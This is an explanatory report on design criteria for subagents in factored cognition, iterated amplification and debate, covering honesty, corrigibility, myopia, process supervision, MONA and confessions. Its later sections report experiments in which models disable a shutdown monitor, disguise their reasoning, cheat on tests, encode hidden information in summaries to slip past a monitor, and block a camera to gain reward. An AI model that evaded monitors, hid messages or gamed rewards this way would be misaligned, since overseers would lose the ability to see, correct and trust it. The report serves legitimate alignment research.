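# Design criteria for subagents in factored cognition, amplification and debate

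## What are the subagents in factored cognition, amplification and debate?

Factored cognition, iterated amplification and debate are related proposals for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to check directly. Researchers at OpenAI and at Ought, a research non-profit, set them out in papers and talks in 2018. These schemes divide the work among several components that exchange messages, whereas an ordinary approach would train one large model to produce an answer. Each component, called a subagent, is a model, or a person standing in for one, that handles a single question or plays a single role. The overseer is the person or trusted system above the subagents that sets the main question, reads messages and supplies the training signal, which is the labels or scores a model learns from.

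Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, sort tasks by where their training signal can come from. A program can score a game of Go, and a person can label a photograph. But nobody can judge a design for a city's transit system just by looking at it, and waiting ten years to see how the trains run is too slow for training. Developers then tend to use a proxy such as user satisfaction, and a model that optimises hard for satisfaction may learn to manipulate its users. The hope behind subagents is that a person who can't judge the whole task can still judge small pieces of it.

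This report uses one medical question as an example throughout: "Is this drug safe for a patient with kidney disease?" The question suits the topic because a good answer draws on pharmacology, blood tests and a medical record that may run to hundreds of pages, and the patient who asks can't judge the answer. Ought's *Delegating open-ended cognitive work* starts from a similar question, whether to get laser eye surgery.

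### Factored cognition

Factored cognition means solving a hard task by splitting it into small subtasks, each done by a worker who sees only that subtask. In a talk from May 2018, Ought described the worker as a human in front of a "workspace" that shows one question. The worker can make notes, ask subquestions, or reply. Every subquestion opens a new workspace for a different person, who may split it again. The questions form a tree, and each answer goes back up to the worker who asked. Each workspace has a budget that the worker divides among the subquestions, which keeps the tree finite.

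Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification* gives a small example. The top worker receives the question "What is 351 × 5019?" and asks two other workers for 300 × 5019 and 50 × 5019. They reply with 1,505,700 and 250,950. The top worker then asks a third subquestion, the sum of these and 5,019, and returns 1,761,669 without having done a long multiplication.

The drug question goes the same way. Suppose the top worker is a pharmacist, and the drug and all its numbers are invented. She asks:

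- How much of the drug leaves the body through the kidneys? (About 80%. The liver removes the rest.)
- How well do this patient's kidneys work? (At about a third of normal capacity.)
- How far can the level in the blood rise before the drug does harm? (To about 1.5 times the usual level.)
- Does the patient take anything else that would push the level up? (No.)

The rest is arithmetic. The patient removes the drug at 0.2 + 0.8 × ⅓, or about 47%, of the normal rate, so the usual dose would settle at roughly 2.1 times the usual blood level, well above the level that causes harm. Half the dose would settle close to normal. The pharmacist therefore replies "not at the usual dose, but yes at half of it". The worker who read the kidney tests never learned which drug the question was about.

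That ignorance is deliberate. A worker starts with only the question and has perhaps 15 minutes, so nobody builds up a private understanding of the problem over days. Whatever carries over from one step to the next has to go into a message that others can read. The drawback is that the pharmacist depends on answers she can't easily check. If the fourth worker overlooks a medicine, the other three replies won't reveal it. According to the taxonomy, a wrong answer in the middle of the tree can spoil the answer at the top unless the workers who use it are careful.

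Isolation also raises a practical problem, because the medical record is too long to fit in a question. Ought solves this with pointers, which are references that a worker can open or pass along unopened. The fourth worker might receive "Does anything in #1 slow the removal of #2?", ask one person to list the medicines in #1, and then ask a separate person about each medicine. With pointers, a tree of short tasks can carry out any algorithm, but the workers still have to think of the algorithm while working in fifteen-minute stretches. Ought's own example of a hard case is an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A normal reader has spent weeks learning the concepts by then, and it isn't clear how a crowd of newcomers could write down a substitute for that learning. Looking back on the talk, Ought added that "factored cognition" properly names the open question of whether complex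 thinking can be split up like this. It is not an alignment method on its own, because someone still has to specify how to train a model with it.

### Amplification and distillation

If every worker asks two others, a tree of workers with $n$ levels needs on the order of $2^n$ people. Iterated amplification avoids this growth by using a model in place of whole branches.

Call the overseer $H$ and the model $X$. In the amplification step, $H$ receives a question, puts a subquestion to a copy of $X$, reads the answer, asks another, and after a fixed number of rounds writes a final answer. In the distillation step, $X$ trains on the resulting pairs of questions and final answers, so that it learns to produce at once what $H$ and several copies of $X$ reached slowly together. The improved $X$ then takes the place of the old copies and the loop starts again:

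$$X_{k+1} = \text{Distill}(\text{Amplify}(H, X_k))$$

$H$ is the same person the whole way through. Only the helper changes.

At the start, $X$ answers at random, and the pharmacist ignores it. She can answer some questions unaided, such as what a given kidney test result means, and $X$ learns to copy those answers. She can then hand such questions to $X$ and work on slightly harder ones, such as how a given loss of kidney function changes the level of a given drug. $X$ learns to answer these as well. At each point, the pharmacist with her helpers is a little better than one helper alone, and $X$ learns to match their answers, which improve as $X$ does. If all goes well, $X$ ends up answering the original question in one pass.

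Iterated amplification requires that a person can break a task into clear parts and do the smallest pieces. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) uses the example of defending a computer network, which a person could split into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. One of the smallest pieces would be judging whether a single line in a log file looks suspicious. The overseer must also get more out of several copies of $X$ than one copy manages alone. Christiano and colleagues point out that the gain can be small, since a team that does 10% better than a single copy can still be used to train it.

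Their experiments support the training loop but don't test the assumptions about people. They tried five toy problems, including finding the shortest path through a graph, with a hand-written program in the role of $H$. They also trained a second model to imitate how $H$ chooses subquestions and combines answers, since a real person could not work through every training example. $X$ learned the tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers. They acknowledge that they have no evidence on whether a pharmacist could split up her own work this cleanly.

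The splitting into parts happens only in training. The finished model need not reason along the pharmacist's lines, and Christiano and colleagues expect that it generally won't. They count this as a strength, because treating a problem as a whole can be much more efficient. But it means that the overseer can read only what passes *between* copies of $X$, not what goes on inside any one of them, which matters a good deal for what to ask of subagents.

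$X_1$ imitates the pharmacist, $X_2$ imitates the pharmacist consulting imitations of herself, and each later round of the loop adds another layer. The loop is meant to approximate the endless version, called HCH, a recursive acronym for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a human answers a question with the help of copies of the same human, each of whom can consult further copies. Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, explained in an interview with Filan (2021) that HCH is appealing because it makes precise one definition of a good answer, the answer a person would give with more time to think and more resources.

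Nobody can build HCH, but it is useful as a standard, and it separates two worries about amplification. An endless hierarchy of sensible people might still give bad answers, or the hierarchy might be fine but the trained model might not resemble it. The model will certainly differ from the hierarchy to some extent, since an infinite tree of people could play perfect chess by checking every possible game and no trained model will do that.

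### Debate

Debate arrives at similar territory from the other side, with a contest in place of a team. In the basic game, which comes from Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, the rules are:

1. Two debaters see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may agree.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A judge reads all of this and decides who won.
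5. The game is zero-sum: one side's win is the other side's loss, and each debater's training pushes it to win as often as possible.

The debaters are normally two copies of one model, so that they are equally capable. The judge is a human with instructions such as "the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing", or, to save time, a model trained to predict the human's decision.

When such a pair debates the drug question, the first debater might answer that the drug is safe at half the usual dose, and the second that it is unsafe at any dose. The second argues that the drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys, and this patient's kidneys barely work. The first replies that halving the dose makes up for that. The second objects that the patient takes an antifungal medicine that also slows the liver's removal of the drug, so even half a dose would build up. The first then shows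 the judge one line of the medical record, which states that the patient stopped taking the antifungal in March. The second debater loses if it has no reply.

The judge has read one line of a long record and hasn't confirmed the 80% figure or looked at the kidney tests. The argument for trusting the verdict anyway is that the second debater could attack any part of the case and had been trained to find the part most likely to fail. The answer depends on the same large tree of considerations that the pharmacist's workers explored. A debate follows a single path down that tree, but the path is evidence about the rest because strong opponents chose it. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go, where one game between strong players gives some evidence about which opening move was better, even to a spectator who couldn't have judged the move directly.

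For this to work, the judge mustn't stop as soon as he feels sure. In the paper's example, the debate is about where to go on vacation. Bali looks better than Alaska until one debater mentions that the passport won't arrive in time, and then looks better again once the other mentions the expedited passport service. A judge could feel confident at each point. The debate ends when a debater has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. A debater also can't switch answers halfway through. If it abandons Alaska for Hawaii, it concedes that Bali beat Alaska and loses.

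Debate depends on a claim by Irving and colleagues that, in this game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They treat this as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others, although they prove that with perfect play a judge of limited power could settle far harder problems than it could check unaided. A single transcript is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a win means little unless the opponent was actually raising the relevant criticisms, as Barnes stressed to Filan. The game is meant to train a model until honest answers win, after which a user can take the model's opening answer and skip the debate.

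### Who does what

| Scheme | Who plays the subagent | Who oversees | What passes between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factored cognition | A worker with one question and a short time limit | Whoever asks the top question; each worker also reads the answers to their own subquestions | Subquestions down, answers up, with pointers to anything long |
| Amplification | A copy of the current model | A human who splits the question and combines the answers, or a model imitating that human | Subquestions and answers; the final answer then becomes training data |
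| Debate | Either of two debaters, normally copies of one model | A human judge, or a model predicting the judge | Two opening answers and a series of short statements, then a verdict that serves as the reward |

The jobs in the second column differ in whether the subagent is defending an answer. In amplification, an independent copy of the model answers each subquestion, and nothing in its training rewards it for a particular final verdict on the drug. A debater that makes a claim about the kidneys is defending an answer it has already committed to, so we would expect its claims to be slanted, and the design includes an opponent to expose them. A worker in a tree has less reason to slant its answer, but if it does, no one has the job of catching it. This is part of why some proposals hold tree workers to an honesty criterion, under which a subagent uses all its computation on the question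 asked and passes every message in plain language.

The schemes also differ in who has to think of the right question. The pharmacist must think to ask about other medicines, whereas in a debate the opponent looks for the awkward question. Irving and colleagues see this as an advantage when the possible subquestions are too many or too subtle for a human to choose among. Debate also takes fewer people to simulate. A tree of 30 workers takes 30 people who know nothing of each other's work, as Barnes noted, while a debate takes three.

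Commercial AI products now commonly delegate work to subagents. In Anthropic's Research feature, a lead agent hands parts of a query to specialised subagents working in parallel, and coding tools such as Codex and Claude Code offer something similar. These systems divide work mainly to get more of it done. Zhang (2026), in *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?*, measured the benefit by running hidden tests on the finished programs, but the drug question has no such automatic score. "Subagent" also has an unrelated meaning in writing about the human mind, where it refers to the competing parts of a single person.

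## Does each subagent have to be aligned?

The pharmacist acts on answers from workers whose reading she can't repeat, and researchers disagree about whether every one of those workers needs to be on her side. Being on her side is usually called intent alignment. Paul Christiano, who devised iterated amplification, explained it to Filan in a 2021 interview as an AI system trying to do what its user wants. The definition is about motives, so a worker who leaves herbal remedies off a list because he thinks the pharmacist only cares about prescriptions is aligned but wrong. A worker who reads the record perfectly and uses it to steer her towards a more expensive drug is not aligned.

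Requiring every subagent to be aligned is demanding. If developers already knew how to give a capable model reliably good motives, they would have much less need for trees of workers. So a weaker requirement would be valuable if it still made the whole system trustworthy.

### Alignment at every step

In *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Cotra (2018) interprets amplification as requiring every step to preserve alignment. She starts from a trade-off between capability and alignment. Developers can train a model on a broad objective, such as how satisfied people are with the eventual results. The model may then find strategies no human would think of, but the objective only approximates what people care about, and the best way to score well on an approximation can be disastrous. Alternatively, they can train the model narrowly, for instance to copy a human expert, which lowers the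 risk considerably, though not to zero, but limits the model to roughly the expert's level. Cotra presents amplification as a way past that level for developers who only know how to align models that copy people.

Her argument has the shape of a proof by induction. The aligned agent at the start is the pharmacist herself, since the first model answers at random and she ignores it. With $H$ for the pharmacist and $X_k$ for the model after $k$ rounds, both arrows have to hold in every round:

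$$X_k \text{ aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{Amplify}(H, X_k) \text{ aligned} \;\Rightarrow\; X_{k+1} \text{ aligned}$$

The amplification step requires a way to call an aligned model many times without the team pursuing things the overseer doesn't want. Cotra is hopeful about this because each copy keeps acting as a human assistant would in each decision. The distillation step requires the fast model to behave as the slow team would have, without acquiring new aims or losing any important part of what the overseer values. Here she relies on training narrow enough to add no new behaviour. Cotra says these properties seem necessary but are probably not sufficient, and that the procedures depend on capabilities nobody has yet.

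Small chances of failure add up in an argument like this. Suppose, for illustration, that each round has an independent 1% chance of permanently spoiling the model's alignment. After 50 rounds, the chance that the model is still aligned is $0.99^{50}$, or about 61%.

The starting point is also open to doubt. In a forum discussion in July 2020, one participant argued that a human isn't aligned even with herself, since most people who suddenly held enormous power would probably do terrible damage by accident. A pharmacist who has fifteen minutes to answer one question seems a much safer starting point than a pharmacist in charge of the world. But if the induction works, her motives end up in systems with far more power than she has ever had.

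### Honest and cheap units

Vaniver (2019), a pseudonymous contributor to the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research site, thought the hope in Christiano's plan was that the small pieces would have an incentive to be honest. A year earlier, he had thought the plan was to chain small aligned things together into a big aligned thing. A separate hope was that the pieces would be cheap, since ten minutes of a person's work costs a few dollars and developers can collect many such samples. He cautioned that he was not speaking for Christiano.

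His honesty criterion has two clauses. When someone asks a unit (his word for a subagent) a question:

1. "all the computation in that unit will be devoted to answering the question";
2. units pass all their messages "where the operator can see them, in plain English".

Clause 1 rules out a worker who spends fourteen minutes on the medical record and the last minute on how to get more work from the pharmacist. Vaniver is concerned here about inner optimisers, processes inside a trained model that pursue goals of their own. Clause 2 rules out side channels, so two workers who wanted to coordinate on something the pharmacist hadn't asked for would have to do it on a page she can read.

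Subagents could communicate in code. One might choose between "no" and "none found" to pass a hidden signal to another. Vaniver replies that training generally discourages this. A human who received the same message wouldn't decode it and would act differently, so a model that did decode it would lose points in any comparison with the human. That seems right as long as human behaviour is the standard. If training scored only the final answers and the code helped to get them right, it's much less clear what would discourage it.

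Shared memory also weakens the guarantee, because if workers can write to a common notebook, one of them can leave something there that affects everyone else's later work. But Vaniver thinks most human reasoning needs something like shared memory.

Clause 2 is also easier for an operator to check. She can check it, at least roughly, by reading the messages. Clause 1 is about what happens inside the unit, so she has to infer whether it holds.

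### The same thing under another name?

Vaniver repeated his view in the July 2020 discussion, after another participant had described amplification as starting with something simple and aligned and then scaling it up. The participant was surprised and quoted Cotra's summary, in which each step is clearly meant to preserve alignment. The participant suggested that the dispute might be only about words. Ought had described an aligned system as one whose cognitive work is all directed at the tasks it is supposed to help with. That is very close to clause 1, which raises the question of what Vaniver had previously thought alignment was.

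Vaniver answered that by "aligned" he had meant something closer to a program that its user is glad to have run. He contrasted this with a program that merely follows its instructions, and with one that merely has no intention of harming its user.

The drug question shows that a program can meet some of these criteria without meeting the others. Suppose the pharmacist forgets to ask about allergies, the workers answer all her questions correctly, and the patient has a severe reaction. The program did what the pharmacist told it to do and wasn't out to get her, but she isn't glad she ran it. Or suppose a worker confuses two medicines with similar names. The worker wasn't out to get her, but it didn't do what she told it to do. She might also be glad she ran a program that was out to get her, if it was waiting for a better chance to harm her.

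So the participant had a point about Ought's gloss, which is much the same as clause 1. Intent alignment is different because it requires the worker to aim at what the pharmacist wants, including things she hasn't thought to ask for. A unit can satisfy Vaniver's criterion with no idea of what she wants beyond an answer to the question it was given. Intent alignment still doesn't guarantee that she will be glad, because a well-meaning worker can be mistaken.

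Cotra's reading seems closer to what Christiano had in mind. Like Cotra, Christiano wrote about a property that amplification should preserve from one round to the next, although the property he settled on wasn't quite alignment. Vaniver's criterion is still interesting as a design, whether or not it was Christiano's.

### Corrigibility

The property was corrigibility. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, uses the word for an agent that helps its users to do the following:

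- find out whether they built the right AI, and correct any mistakes they made;
- stay informed about how it behaves, and avoid unpleasant surprises;
- make better decisions and clarify their own preferences;
- acquire resources and remain in effective control of them;
- make sure that their AI systems keep doing all of this.

This is a broad use of a term that had often referred to narrower behaviour, such as respecting an off switch.

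Being aligned includes being honest with the overseer. Christiano says that an agent without an accurate model of human values could still predict some preferences, such as the wish not to be lied to. He also argues that judging whether a plan would mislead someone is fairly easy compared with inventing a clever deception. A model that can invent the deception should therefore also be able to tell that the overseer would object.

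But a worker can leave the pharmacist uninformed without lying to her. To keep her informed and unsurprised, it has to volunteer things she didn't ask about. To help her correct mistakes, it may have to tell her that she asked the wrong question. This conflicts with clause 1, because a worker that considers what the pharmacist might have overlooked isn't spending all its computation on her question. She could avoid the conflict by adding "and is there anything else I should know?" to every question, but the work would be slower and the replies longer.

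Christiano prefers corrigibility mainly because it should make small errors shrink. A model with a slightly distorted picture of what the pharmacist values would ordinarily try to pass that picture on to its successors, so the distortion would persist or grow. But even an imperfect picture can include her preference for a better one, so a corrigible model helps her improve it. He calls this a broad basin of attraction, and compares it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam. The 61% figure above rests on the assumption that every failure is permanent. Christiano thinks most small failures aren't, and that the dangerous ones are those big enough to destroy corrigibility. He had previously argued that amplification should preserve "benignity", meaning that the agent optimises in line with its users' preferences, and he writes that he should have argued for corrigibility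 instead.

It also matters why the agent accepts correction. If it does so only because it shares the overseer's long-term values and sees correction as a means to them, a small divergence in values could make the two adversaries. Christiano would rather have an agent that acts on the overseer's short-term preferences. Such an agent switches off when she presses the off button because she wants it to.

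No experiment backs these arguments. Christiano warns at the start of the post that it rambles, and he concedes that the reasoning isn't formal. He also grants that if a model has to learn corrigibility, the learning can fail on unfamiliar inputs, and that corrigibility doesn't adequately protect against this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about alignment, objects that a system might seem corrigible while it is less capable than humans, then do something extreme when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape the reasoning itself and wouldn't be a principle that the system explicitly considers. This disagreement seems hard to settle without such a system to study.

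### Myopia

Myopia means caring only about the present step or answer, and not about its later effects. In the 2020 discussion, Vaniver described honesty as quite similar to myopia, because both are about "just doing what's in front of you". A myopic system asked for two times two replies "four" because that is the answer, without first working out which reply would lead to a future it prefers. He compared this to a bureaucracy in which everyone just does their job. An outsider can understand what is happening there by following the official paperwork, since nobody will set up a shadow bureaucracy unless asked to.

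In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards, myopia has a simple formal counterpart. The learner tries to maximise a sum of rewards $r_t$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the later ones count:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The learner is myopic when $\gamma = 0$. Suppose a worker earns one point for every useful answer. A clear answer earns the point now and ends the exchange. A vague answer earns nothing now but brings the pharmacist back with two more questions, worth a point each. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the vague answer is worth $0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71$ points, more than the one point for the clear answer. At $\gamma = 0$, the vague answer is worth nothing and the clear answer is still worth one point.

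A myopic worker can still be dishonest. If the point goes to whichever answer the pharmacist likes, the worker will tell her what she wants to hear. And training a model with $\gamma = 0$ doesn't guarantee that the finished model ignores the future.

Vaniver also guessed, in an aside, that no myopic system can be corrigible, although a larger system built from myopic parts might be. He didn't explain why, but presumably it's because keeping the pharmacist informed and in control concerns what happens after the current answer, which a myopic worker ignores. But the agent Christiano favours looks like a counterexample, because it acts on the overseer's current preferences, and these include hearing about mistakes.

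Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, argues more formally that the two are compatible. In an October 2025 version, Hudson remarked that myopic goals are often corrigible but perform worse, and the current version gives a way to prevent that loss of performance. Hudson counts a goal as corrigible if the agent would act the same way even if it were guaranteed that no official update could change its goal, so such an agent has no reason to avoid updates.

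One of the paper's examples is an agent that walks across a grid to a target. On the way it must cross a tile that sometimes triggers a request to shut down, and a button off to one side disables these requests. With invented numbers, the agent's options might be worth:

| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
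| Go straight, accept shutdown | 5 | 10 + bonus |
| Press the button first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Press the button first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9 + bonus |

Under the original goal, the agent goes straight and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it takes the detour to the button. Hudson's solution is to let the agent refuse without penalty, and to reward each action immediately with the value it would have had *if the agent had refused*, plus a small bonus for accepting shutdown. The agent then does best by going straight and accepting, as the designers wanted.

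The transformed agent is myopic because only the immediate reward counts, but it still plans well because that reward includes a prediction about the long run. Hudson points out that making the goal myopic in this way isn't enough by itself. If designers reward each action with its ordinary long-run value and set $\gamma$ to zero, the agent still protects its goal. The pharmacist would make the same mistake if she graded each answer by how well she expected the whole case to turn out, since her workers would again have a stake in the outcome.

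Vaniver and Hudson may not really disagree, since Hudson's corrigibility is much narrower than Christiano's. Hudson's version requires the agent not to resist updates, but doesn't require it to tell anyone that an update is needed. Hudson says the underlying goal has to make the agent keep people informed enough to know when to shut it down.

In the paper's experiment, Hudson gave three language models coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting the tests, and told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it saw a plan to cheat. When the models learned that they could disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time. When the prompt gave them the transformed goal instead, they disabled it 1% of the time, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from about 17% to almost none. They still cheated 92% of the time. This isn't a failure of the method, since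 passing the tests was the goal they had been given, but it shows that models can accept correction while continuing to do what needs correcting. The experiment changed only the prompt, so it can't show whether training would produce a lasting disposition.

### A truthful worker that doesn't care

In the earlier example, a worker is asked "Does anything in #1 slow the removal of #2?", where #1 is the patient's record and #2 is the drug. Suppose this worker is truthful but completely indifferent to the patient. It finds nothing that slows the drug's removal and correctly replies "no". While reading the record, it also saw that the patient once had a severe allergic reaction to the drug.

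| Property | What it requires of one subagent | What it leaves open | Does the worker mention the allergy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty criterion | Spend all computation on the question; pass all messages in plain language where the operator can see them | Whether it was the right question, and whether the answer is correct | No, because nobody asked |
| Myopia | Care only about the present answer | What counts as a good answer; it could be a flattering one | Only if this answer's score depends on it |
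| Corrigibility, in Christiano's sense | Keep the overseer informed and in control, and help her to find and fix mistakes | How to define it precisely, and whether it survives unfamiliar inputs | Yes, if it sees that the allergy matters |
| Intent alignment | Try to do what the overseer wants | Whether it understands what she wants and is able to do it | Yes, if it thinks that she would want to know |

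The indifferent worker fully meets the honesty criterion, yet the pharmacist recommends half a dose to someone who shouldn't take the drug at all. She needed to ask, "Has the patient ever reacted badly to this drug?", and the worker would have answered truthfully.

With a weaker requirement on the workers, the system depends more on whoever chooses the questions. Vaniver, who sees this as a problem, doubts that honest units are enough to make a system both general and safe. He thinks a great deal depends on the overseer's manual, or on how the people who supplied the training data learned to do the job. This may be tolerable for a drug, since any sensible list of questions will include allergies. On a new kind of problem, nobody knows what belongs on the list, so a worker that volunteers information is much more useful.

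But indifference has an advantage, because a worker that cares about the patient has a motive to shade its answers. If it privately thinks the drug is too risky, it might exaggerate an interaction so that the pharmacist says no. Corrigibility is supposed to give the benefits of caring without this drawback, because the pharmacist doesn't want anyone to mislead her, even for the patient's good. But corrigibility is harder to check than honesty, because a corrigible worker also has to volunteer what the pharmacist would want to know. She can catch a lie by finding one message that contradicts what the worker knew, but to catch an omission she has to know what the worker should have said, in which case she would probably have asked about it.

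### Honesty, truth and competence

Honesty in the ordinary sense means saying what you believe. A true answer matches the facts, and a competent worker is good at finding them. Honesty, truth and competence are easy to confuse because they usually occur together.

Consider three workers who each receive the question about other medicines:

- The first reads the whole record carefully and replies "no". The patient also takes a herbal remedy that slows the drug's removal, but never told the doctor. The answer is honest and competent but false.
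- The second skims the record, misses a medicine on page 212 and replies "no". This answer is honest and false too, but here the worker is to blame.
- The third misreads a date and believes that the patient still takes the antifungal, which would slow the drug's removal. It wants the pharmacist to approve the drug, so it replies "no". The patient actually stopped taking the antifungal in March, so the answer is true, but the worker was trying to deceive her.

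Honest answers can also mislead as a group. A helper might overrate a certain kind of evidence, such as small early trials, and sincerely try to explain its reasoning clearly. The pharmacist could question it for an hour, get an honest reply every time, and still end up believing something false, with more conviction the clearer the explanations were.

Vaniver's criterion refers to "answering the question" but doesn't mention belief. On a loose reading, a model could satisfy both clauses by devoting all its computation to finding the reply that the pharmacist is most likely to accept, and then writing it out in plain English where she can see it. To rule this out, "answering" has to mean giving the answer that the unit itself takes to be true. This is awkward for whoever marks the answers, because comparing them with the facts will reward the third worker, the only one who tried to deceive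 her, and penalise the first.

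## How can a subagent be trained to be honest?

Training can only reward what someone can score, and nobody can score honesty directly because it depends on what the subagent believes. Developers instead score something they hope correlates with honesty, such as how closely an answer matches a person's or whether each step looks sensible. A dishonest subagent can do well on each of the main signals, though some make this much harder than others.

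### Imitation

The simplest method is to have people answer short questions and reward the model for matching their answers. Vaniver describes schemes that begin this way and only later switch to training the system to answer questions well. A person doing a ten-minute task usually has no reason to deceive anyone and can write "I don't know" when stuck. Training a model to copy such people doesn't reward it for working out what the pharmacist would like to hear.

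But a statement that was true of the person who wrote a training example can be false when the model repeats it. If the people who wrote the examples read the whole record and then wrote "I read the whole record", the model learns to write that sentence whether or not it has read the record.

Imitation also goes wrong when the model knows more than the people it imitates. Suppose people miss a drug interaction in 30 records out of 100, and the model could find it in all of them. The model gets its best score by predicting which 30 the people would miss and answering "no" to those. So imitation rewards honesty only where the people were honest and knew at least as much as the model. It also keeps the model near human level, which gives developers a reason to try other training methods.

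### Process-based supervision

Process-based supervision rewards steps that the overseer endorses, without waiting to see the results. *Thoughts on process-based supervision* traces the idea through an essay by Holden Karnofsky and an earlier post by Ought, and notes that Karnofsky got it mainly from Christiano.

Ought (2022) contrasts two ways to train a business adviser. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns which trades, product launches and hires worked, so it comes to favour whatever looks good in hindsight. A process-based adviser copies decisions that look good, before their results are known, to a human supervisor who has examined them thoroughly with AI tools.

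Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* gives two reasons to prefer process-based supervision. In the short term, it works for tasks such as long-range forecasting and policy decisions, where there are no outcomes to train on. In the long term, it avoids systems that learn to game an outcome measure. Ought explained on a forum in August 2022 that this matters for honesty because, when one score trains a whole system end to end, the score does not show whether the system has the right intent or is faking it during training.

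Ought's example in that discussion was the question "Was this a double-blind study?" It splits into the questions of whether the participants and the researchers were blinded, then whether there was a placebo, and eventually "Does this paragraph state there was a placebo?" The smallest model returns a confidence level and the most relevant phrases from the paragraph. The pharmacist could likewise ask whether one page of the record mentions an antifungal, and read the line the worker quotes.

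One participant worried that the small parts would themselves be misaligned. Ought replied that hidden scheming is less likely in smaller models, and that narrow, well-specified tasks make it easier to collect feedback and search for failures. It also conceded that developers probably can't avoid end-to-end training entirely.

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* reports that a reward model, which scores solutions, was much more reliable when its training data covered the individual steps. OpenAI added that nobody knew how far this would generalise. Mathematics is a favourable case because a reader can often check a single step on its own.

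A dishonest worker can still do well under process-based supervision by writing steps that look right to the overseer. It might reach its answer in some other way and write the steps afterwards, so this kind of supervision depends heavily on whether the stated reasoning is faithful to how the worker reached its answer.

### Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the idea into a reinforcement learning method, named after "myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval". A MONA learner is myopic, so it picks each action $a$ in a situation $s$ to maximise only

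$$r_{\text{MONA}}(s,a) = r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without looking at what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only plans whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control its current situation and rewards but not later ones, while an ordinary agent has an incentive to control both. Because the current rewards include a person's approval, a MONA agent still has a reason to mislead that person.

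The team compared ordinary training with MONA in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, a language model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The rewards for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests that its bad code passed. With MONA, it earned less measured reward but wrote code that did better on separate high-quality tests.

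The loan environment is closest to a tree of subagents. The model first rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The model then accepted or rejected the application after seeing only the rewritten text. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, so the model could decide much more accurately if its rewrite conveyed nationality without the monitor detecting it.

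The ordinary learner conveyed the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a very low debt-to-income ratio for a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but warned about an extremely low margin for an English teacher with identical finances. The monitor read every word and rarely objected. Vaniver had expected any comparison with a human to penalize coded messages, but this training scored results instead, and a code appeared in ordinary English. The MONA learner scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and its decisions stayed just as accurate when the researchers changed the applicants' nationalities.

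The monitor's penalty seems to have had little effect. In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, so it rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary learner still hid the information. They suspect that the model already tended not to mention nationality before training.

The last environment was a simple grid in which an agent earns a point for each box it pushes into a hole. A camera watches the hole and ends the game after one box. An ordinary learner blocked the camera with one box so that it could score with both, but a MONA learner didn't. When the team added random noise to the approval, good behaviour became less consistent, but even with a lot of noise they could choose a planning horizon that gave strong performance without cheating.

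The learner resumed cheating when approval depended on results. In a variant of the loan task, a frozen copy of the model made the decision, and the copy's success determined the summary's approval. The learner again conveyed nationality through the summary's tone, and the frozen copy detected it.

Like other forms of myopia, MONA doesn't prevent a lie that is rewarded within a single step. It also reduces performance, because the agent won't learn good strategies whose value the overseer can't see in advance. Hudson says that process-based supervision and MONA only partly make up for the performance lost to myopic goals. Farquhar and colleagues developed MONA for future systems whose plans people may be unable to evaluate, and they don't recommend it for today's systems.

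### Confessions

A developer can also leave the main answer alone and ask the model for a second one about how it behaved. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that learned to do this. After the model answers, a system message asks for a report with three parts:

- every instruction and objective, explicit or implicit, that the answer should have met;
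- an analysis of whether the answer met each of them;
- any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores the report for honesty and completeness. This score never affects the reward for the main answer. If a model cheats on a test and then admits it, the model keeps any reward it got by cheating and receives additional reward for the admission.

On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI defines this figure as a share of all cases, including those where the model followed its instructions. If the model misbehaved in half of the cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to nearly 9% of its misbehaviour.

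The judge doesn't know what happened, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that training should still favor honesty because it is the easiest way to score well. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it does better by cheating. In its confession, it might again have a 50% chance of fooling the judge with a lie, but it can also point to the line of code where it cheated. If the judge accepts that admission more than half the time, confessing is the better choice.

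This is supported by an experiment in which OpenAI trained the model against a weak judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" after an eleven-word sentence. As training went on, the judge became worse at spotting failures in the letters. The same judge scored the model's confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all of its failures.

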